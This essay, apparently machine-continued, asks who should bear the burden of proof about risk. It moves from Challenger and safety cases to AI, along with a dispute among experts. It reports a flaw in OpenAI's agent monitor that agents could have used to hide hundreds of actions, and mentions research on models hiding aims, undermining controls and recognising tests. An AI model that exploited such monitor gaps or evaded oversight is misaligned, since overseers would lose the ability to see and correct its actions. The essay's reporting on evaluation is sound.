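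(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This was strong evidence that cold damages the seals. But it wasn't proof that the shuttle would be lost, because all seven of those flights had landed safely.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records of the Challenger launch, thinks the story of managers bullying engineers is too simple. NASA had already accepted some damage to the O-rings as a normal risk, and anyone who wanted to change an accepted rule was expected to bring figures. On her account, the engineers lost partly because they contradicted their own earlier assessments on the eve of the launch and didn't have the figures ready. This explains why sensible people shifted the burden of proof onto the engineers, but it doesn't justify doing so, since no shuttle had flown in such cold before.

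### How likely a harm has to be

What should the engineers have had to show? Economists and decision theorists answer such questions by comparing the expected costs of acting and of waiting. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *e* the precaution's effectiveness, meaning the share of the risk that it removes. People who do nothing face an expected loss of *pL*. People who take the precaution pay *C* and still face the risk that remains, so their expected cost is *C* + (1 − *e*)*pL*. The precaution is worth taking if

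*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*.

Subtracting (1 − *e*)*pL* from both sides leaves *C* < *epL*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If a flood barrier costs £1 million, a flood would cost £50 million, and the barrier is certain to work, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. If the barrier removes only half of the risk, the threshold is 1/(0.5 × 50), or 4%.

| Chance of a flood | Expected cost with no barrier | With a perfect barrier | With a barrier that halves the risk |
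|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 10% | 5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 49% | 24.5 | 1 | 13.25 |

A council that refuses to build until a flood is more likely than not would still not build in the case shown in the last row, where it accepts an expected loss of 24.5 to avoid spending 1 on a barrier. That standard makes sense in a lawsuit over money, where making an innocent person pay is about as bad as leaving a victim without compensation. It would make sense for a perfect barrier only if the barrier cost half as much as the flood.

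Whether a critic's competence matters to a decision also depends on the threshold. In the invented example of the dams, a competent critic's warning raised the chance of danger to about 7.5%, while an ignorant critic's left it at 2%. If the threshold is 4%, people living below the dam should act on the competent warning but not on the ignorant one, so a builder who exposes the critic's ignorance changes what they should do. If the threshold is 1%, they should have acted before anyone spoke, and if it is 10%, neither warning is enough.

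Suppose that delaying Challenger's launch by a day cost $1 million and that losing a shuttle cost $2 billion, leaving out the crew. If warmer weather would have removed the extra danger, the engineers needed to show only that the cold added more than 1 in 2,000 to the chance of losing the shuttle. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Which estimate to accept mattered far more than whether anyone could prove that the motor would fail.

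The formula leaves out an option people often have, which is to wait a little, learn more and then decide. Waiting is risky, though, if the harm may happen before they decide or can't be reversed.

### Objections to acting on a threshold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They point out that there are no past cases to draw on, no tested theory, and no way to check whether a forecaster is good at predicting something that happens at most once. They regard the estimates as guesses that look like measurements, and they think a government owes its citizens a better justification before it restricts them.

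Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how the estimates arise, but how much this matters depends on how burdensome the precaution is. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the AI specialists put it at 3%. If a policy is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%, only the specialists' estimate justifies it, so the numbers don't settle the question. If the threshold is 0.01%, both estimates justify the policy, and the lower one would still do so if it were thirty times too high. People who reject that policy are also relying on a probability, one below 0.01%, and they have no better record to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. Their objection is a strong argument against a ban but a weak one against requiring accidents to be reported.

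The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that a rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid every action, including the precautions themselves. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator who keeps a drug off the market while testing continues may let patients die. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. It dropped that requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that the rats' cancers came from a process that doesn't occur in people.

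Sunstein's argument defeats the slogan "better safe than sorry" but not the formula, because the risks of a precaution belong in *C*. If the flood barrier also had a 1% chance of causing damage of 100 elsewhere, its expected cost would rise from 1 to 2, and the threshold for a perfect barrier would rise from 2% to 4%. The same applies to AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that a pause would be undesirable partly because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. That is a serious risk of a pause, and it belongs in *C*. But it is a prediction about what other governments would do, so a builder who relies on it should have to support it with evidence, as a critic would.

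The last objection is that very large stakes seem to justify anything. If *L* is 8 billion lives and a precaution does as much harm as losing 1,000 lives, the threshold is 1 in 8 million. A stranger could then demand that every radio transmitter on Earth be switched off for a year because the signals might provoke hostile aliens, and nobody could prove that the chance was below 1 in 8 million.

One reply is that the precaution, like the dropped pencil in the collider dispute, seems as likely to cause the disaster as to prevent it, so *e* is about zero and no probability can exceed the threshold. A critic who appeals to enormous stakes therefore has to show that her precaution would reduce that particular risk. This doesn't solve the problem, because someone can always describe a disaster with a slightly better remedy, and philosophers disagree about whether to ignore probabilities below some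 cut-off. But most of the dispute over AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A median estimate among researchers of a 5% or 10% chance of catastrophe would, if correct, justify many precautions even if far less than the whole of humanity were at stake, though the reliability of that estimate is the weak point in their case.

### Evidence that only builders hold

In 1863 an English court heard the case of a Mr Byrne, who was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upper window and hit him. He couldn't say what had gone wrong, because he hadn't been upstairs. The judges reasoned that barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless, so they shifted the duty to produce evidence to the dealer, who was the only one who had any.

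Critics of AI are often in Byrne's position, because companies keep most training records, test results and agents' logs private. Patterson could bypass Kehoe's laboratory because lead from petrol had settled in the sea and in polar ice, where anyone with the right equipment could measure it. An unreleased model leaves no such traces. If a company asks for proof that its models misbehave but withholds the logs, critics will fail to produce that proof whether or not the models misbehave, so their failure is hardly evidence of safety.

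Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, including protecting trade secrets and keeping weaknesses from attackers. These reasons support showing the evidence only to a few trusted people, as the biologist might show her method to government testers, but they don't justify treating the critic as having lost the argument.

In a trial between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documents and found several new weaknesses, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Without that access, an outsider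 who suspected such a gap would have had no way to prove it.

The public saw much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the evaluators published a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose what it had removed.

### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI accepted, in principle, that builders should have to show that their systems are safe. Its head of global affairs wrote that the law should make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place" (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He conceded that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules". A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company now wrote "explicit safety cases" before any training run it expected to increase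 capability significantly. He explained that older company policies had focused on releasing finished models and had not covered development (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman*).

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Whoever writes one states a claim, such as "no agent in this training run can reach the internet", divides it into smaller claims about the network, the monitoring and the model's behaviour, and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. That is a more reasonable standard than proof of no risk, but someone has to decide what counts as safe enough.

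OpenAI set out its plans on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It says structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. The detailed guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, having models attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, limiting how often a model may recognise that it is in a test, and pausing a run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. They don't cover the use of a model after training, inside the company or outside it.

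This moves the duty to produce evidence onto the builder. An engineer at OpenAI who is uneasy about a training run should no longer have to prove that it will go wrong. The company had acted on the same principle in August, when it held back its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

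OpenAI has said less about the standard of proof. Its guidelines describe good practice, but they don't specify what probability of harm should stop a run or how strong the evidence must be. OpenAI also remains the judge. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and that the company's own advisory group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Under a similar rule at NASA in 1986, contractors were supposed to prove that a flight was ready, but the rule failed in one evening, when NASA, their customer, was impatient and no outsider was on the call.

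The British offshore oil industry follows a stricter model. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government made operators submit a safety case to a regulator, who had to accept it before the platform could operate. Even outside review can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An independent adviser had endorsed its safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had missed the hazard that probably destroyed it.

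### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check a safety case against the records behind it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI soon published four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for how they should work, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

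On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

The terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six spending four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the one it had proposed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly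 to help OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

All this falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees at all. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to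 deepen the arrangements over time.

The rules on publication are better than those Kehoe's laboratory worked under. The blogger thezvi sets out Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't confirm it independently, it can publish it only with a formal statement from OpenAI, but it can report a refusal to provide one. Readers will at least know that something is missing, which the summary of the summer trial could not have shown them. But thezvi notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and a company's safety case is worth little if the company doesn't follow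 its rules.

When a developer chooses its own examiners, agrees on the questions with them and decides how to respond to their findings, it takes on a duty to produce evidence but not a burden of proof. It can carry on even if the evidence is weak, unless a law or a contract that someone else can enforce requires it to stop.

Amodei has moved towards such a law. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass a technical inspection before entering service. On 30 November he published an outline of possible legislation. Its proposals include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to halt the development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Common Dreams adds that companies would have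 to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

The power to halt a model and the thresholds place the burden of proof differently. An official who may stop a model she judges too dangerous will probably have to make a case against it, so the model goes ahead if the evidence is inconclusive. With the same evidence, a company that must meet a threshold before continuing has to wait. Legislators could adopt both, but adopting only the power to halt would leave the burden roughly where Kehoe wanted it.

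Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that they didn't say how anyone would enforce this. They want to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI published its own models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A regulator would therefore have to take the company's word for when it must start proving its safeguards are adequate.

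## When the critics are experts themselves

NASA's managers couldn't tell Roger Boisjoly that he didn't understand booster rockets, because he worked on the seals he was worried about. They asked him for proof instead. Anyone who wants to dismiss an expert's warning needs a reason other than ignorance, so the way people respond to expert critics can show whether ignorance was ever their real objection to the others.

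Suppose a builder says he ignores a warning because the critic has no technical training. If that is his real reason, he should give the same warning more weight when it comes from someone with that training. He can pass this consistency test without accepting the warning. In the dam example, a dam was still much more likely to be safe than dangerous even after a competent critic's warning, so a builder might reasonably still expect it to hold. But he should either become a little less confident or give a reason for discounting this expert that he would also apply to an expert who agreed with him.

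Someone who dismisses critics for lacking technical knowledge, but also disregards critics who have it, may still be right about the risk. The inconsistency shows only that lack of knowledge wasn't his real objection. Rachel Carson's opponents were inconsistent in this way, since they largely ignored Robert Rudd, who had reached the same conclusions and whose credentials they couldn't fault.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

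On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". He also denied that AI developers' fear of extinction was a marketing stunt, saying that executives sounded calmer in the press than in private.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who has studied whether models can hide harmful aims, backed him publicly the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Other senior people followed, including Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm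 Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Endorsements like Geoffrey Hinton's can easily become stronger claims as people repeat them. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". NDTV then reported that Hinton says there is a 10% chance. A reader who counted Hubinger and Hinton as two separate estimates would be mistaking Hinton's acceptance of Hubinger's figure for an estimate of his own.

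Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what his colleagues believed after about three years at the two companies, and Hubinger's post corroborated that report. The post was much weaker evidence for the claim about AI itself. An employee who resigns gives up his salary, so he is probably sincere, but sincere people are often wrong.

It is also reasonable to discount any single resignation, however good the person's credentials, because some staff might become convinced of disaster even if there were no danger. Suppose two companies employ 3,000 technical staff between them and this is true of 1%. That makes 30 people, and it would be surprising if none of them ever quit in public. Coxon's thread would be stronger evidence if researchers rarely became convinced of disaster without good cause.

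Few of the attacks on Coxon were of this kind. Marcus saw false statements about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and a thread that called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media accounts that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and says that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the accusation. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings and deserve scepticism. In October, thezvi, who is worried about AI, claimed in *AI #189* that personal attacks had become the main strategy against the warnings. One side's description of its opponents is weak evidence of how common the attacks were, but Marcus, who rejects Coxon's conclusion, had noticed them too.

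### What objectors say once the critic is an expert

The Prospect article is a good case for the consistency test because its writer applies part of it himself. He finds it odd that a "junior researcher" set off the panic and suggests that Coxon and Hubinger might be mere foot soldiers, but he grants that nobody could say this of Hinton. Hinton's agreement still doesn't make the writer take the warning more seriously. He says the real counter-argument is about "the framing", not the numbers. He thinks that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that journalists therefore believe its employees whether they promise wonders or predict doom. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint that the news media ignore other critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

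This is a reasonable complaint about journalism, but Coxon's age and rank add nothing to it, since it would be just as reasonable if he were 60 and ran a laboratory. It also doesn't help anyone decide whether Hubinger's 10% is too high, because a journalist can be too credulous towards someone who happens to be right.

One of Marcus's objections applies to Hinton as much as to Coxon. He sees little reason to think that people at AI companies have broad expertise beyond their technical work, and says that those who predict extinction know "not the slightest thing about how war works". Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* agrees that most of them know very little about the fields their scenarios depend on. This is a charge of epistemic trespassing, and it also applies to anyone who offers reassurance that people would win a war against machines.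 That is a judgement about war, and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, needs evidence about war as much as Coxon does.

The technology critic Paris Marx has a different objection to insiders. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx doubts that the industry can be trusted to say where its technology is heading. That doubt is reasonable when applied to executives, who may profit if investors think their product is immensely powerful, but it is harder to apply to an employee who has just left.

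If listeners accept both Marx's objection and the lack-of-standing reply, nobody can warn them, because they will dismiss outsiders as too ignorant and insiders as having something to sell. Different people usually make these objections, so no individual need be inconsistent. But readers who agree with both should try to describe someone whose warning they would take seriously. If they can't, they have decided in advance to ignore testimony and should look at the evidence directly.

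### Yann LeCun on Dario Amodei

Yann LeCun told Fortune that Dario Amodei was "completely deluded", and later in the interview called him "crazy". It would have been hard to accuse Amodei of technical ignorance, since he had led research on language models before he ran a company that sells them. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun instead blamed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much money and effort into AI safety. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI laboratories make bad decisions out of "paranoia". He pointed out that the husband of Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, co-founded one of the main organisations that fund AI safety work. Amodei has denied being an adherent, and Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

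A close group can persuade itself of something false, and LeCun may be right that this one has. But that would explain at most how Amodei came to be afraid. It doesn't fit Hinton or Yoshua Bengio well, because both worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn about extinction. Someone could just as easily attribute LeCun's calm to his business, since his company, AMI Labs, is building a different kind of AI for industry.

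LeCun's arguments about the technology are a separate matter. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on bad containment, but he has also argued for years that models trained mainly on text lack a working understanding of the physical world, and that engineers will build limits into the goals of whatever replaces them. In 2024 he compared urgent work on controlling superintelligence to demanding to know, in 1925, how to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Engineers did make those airliners safe, but it took decades of work on designs that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen.

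The comparison is a good argument against detailed safety rules for machines that don't exist. It is a weaker argument against worrying, because engineers were still alive after each crash to learn from it. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for engineers to learn from failures in the same way. People who fear a loss of control think the first serious failure might be impossible to correct. LeCun could be right, but calling Amodei deluded isn't evidence that AI will improve that gradually.

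### Goldman and Anderson on conflicting experts

A layperson reading all this is in a difficult position. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal observes that some smart people take the danger of extinction seriously while others call it hysterical nonsense.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this problem in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't follow the technical reasoning of either. Goldman thought the novice could still use five sources of evidence:

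1. The arguments the experts give. The novice can notice whether one of them answers the other's objections, though a quick and fluent answer may only show practice at debating.
2. How many other experts agree with each side.
3. What people who can judge expertise think of the two, including the credentials they have awarded them.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records. A novice can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right.

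Goldman argued that additional experts who agree with a claim strengthen the case for it only to the extent that they would have been likely to disagree if it were false. If a guru's followers would believe whatever he told them, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone.

In 2011 Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that ordinary people with internet access can judge which scientific testimony to trust. She proposed that they first rank speakers by expertise, from people with no scientific training to leading researchers in the relevant field. They should then look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest, misleading quotation, or persistent misrepresentation of opponents, and signs of irresponsibility, such as avoiding peer review or repeating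 a refuted claim without answering the refutation. Finally, they should check whether the remaining experts agree. Her main example was climate change, on which the overwhelming majority did.

### Hinton and Bengio against LeCun

These criteria expose cranks quite well. They do much worse with three men who shared the Turing Award.

The three have similar credentials, although Hinton also has a Nobel prize. The juries were rewarding research on neural networks, not the ability to predict a catastrophe. All three would be at the top of Anderson's ranking if the field is machine learning, but none would be if it includes security, biology and politics.

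Experts on both sides have interests that could bias them. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, which would find it harder to raise money if donors saw no danger. LeCun's company would probably gain if customers decided that language models were a dead end, and could lose from heavy regulation of AI. A layperson can reasonably listen to all three with some suspicion, but that doesn't help her decide which of them to believe.

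Their track records are mixed, too. Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text alone would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but within about a year chatbots were answering questions about this correctly. All three had earlier bet correctly on neural networks when much of their field had given up on the approach, but none of these forecasts was about a catastrophe.

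LeCun and Bengio debated the danger of AI in Toronto in June 2023. A small share of the audience moved to LeCun's side, which may reflect how well the two men spoke that evening more than how dangerous AI is. A layperson would do better to write down each man's main argument and see whether the other has answered it. Bengio's side needs to answer LeCun's point that nobody can design safeguards for an unknown machine, and LeCun needs to answer Bengio's point that some failures can't be corrected afterwards.

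Counting experts slightly favours Hinton and Bengio over LeCun, and surveys of AI researchers are also evidence against the claim that the risk is zero. But the three men's views are far from independent. LeCun worked under Hinton early in his career, LeCun and Bengio were colleagues at Bell Labs, and the three wrote a well-known review of their field together in 2015.

Suppose, as in the dams example, that the starting risk is 2% and that each of the three is as accurate as the competent critic, who warned about 80% of dangerous dams and 20% of safe ones. If they reached their views independently, Hinton's and Bengio's warnings and LeCun's denial together raise the estimated risk to about 7.5%. If Bengio would have agreed with Hinton whatever the truth was, the two warnings count as one, LeCun's denial cancels it, and the estimate stays at 2%. No layperson can measure how much Hinton influenced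 Bengio, and perhaps Bengio couldn't either.

Their shared training is another reason to doubt the reply that critics lack standing. The three know much the same things about how neural networks work but still disagree about the risk of extinction, so a person could learn everything they have in common and take either side.

Anderson's last step fails because there is no consensus to adopt. Her criteria still give laypeople good reason not to be certain in either direction. They can also look for narrower claims on which the experts agree. For instance, LeCun and METR's investigators both found serious faults in how OpenAI had contained its agents, so laypeople can accept that finding with some confidence while leaving the larger dispute open.

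### Outsiders who offer reassurance

If critics must understand neural networks before anyone listens to their warnings, the same standard applies to psychologists who offer reassurance. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard who doesn't build AI, has both made and received the objection that a speaker lacks the relevant expertise. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his complaint that discussions of the danger are "unmoored from" several fields, including evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI".

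Readers had already made the same complaint about Pinker. In comments on a 2022 debate, collected under *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, one admirer was sad to see him argue for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence or corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it). Taken alone, this is the courtier's reply. Another commenter did better by quoting Pinker's remark about a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". The argument about subgoals doesn't require a lust for anything, so the remark contains a specific mistake that readers can check without knowing who Pinker is.

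In September 2026 Pinker declined a challenge to debate Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and instead offered written arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He objects to predictions of extinction, but he calls the dangers of AI real in the letter's subtitle. According to a summary on the Chinese site IT Home, he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained agents seriously, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

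Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes the first of Pinker's four arguments in full. Pinker thinks people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that can grow into omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

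Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He concedes that this growth must level off eventually, but sees no good argument that it will stop just below the human level. He adds that researchers have found a general factor of ability in rats and primates as well as in people, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets. He also points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop failing at sums such as two trophies plus one, which later models could do easily, and that in 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially".

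Neither man builds AI, so neither could win by comparing credentials, and Alexander's answer to this argument doesn't rely on them. He also calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but says he will address the arguments before making that case. Pinker's track record, the fifth kind of evidence on Goldman's list, is fair evidence that he is a poor guide to how fast models improve. *AI 2027* should be judged by the same standard, because its forecasters have since moved their own dates back by more than two years.

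The record does not refute all of Pinker's argument. A model that can count trophies may still have to wait months for the result of an experiment, however intelligent it becomes. And even if Alexander is right that models will surpass people, he still needs a separate argument that they would harm people.

Pinker continued the exchange on 23 November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in Rand's voice, gives Alexander's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone as 25–30% and quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". That description may be true of Alexander's figure, but it would be equally true of a confident figure close to zero. Robbins's narrator also notes that both men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without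 banning it.

Jerry Kaplan, who has worked on AI as an entrepreneur and teaches at Stanford, has more technical standing than either of them. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk records Kaplan's view that extinction by AI is a "made-up risk" that people have absorbed from films. Kaplan doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it about as likely as a hostile landing by aliens. Anyone who dismissed Coxon as too junior should give Kaplan's opinion some weight, and Hinton's at least as much. But readers can check Kaplan's comparison without any expertise, because several companies say openly that they are trying to build machines more intelligent than people, while nobody is trying to bring aliens to Earth.
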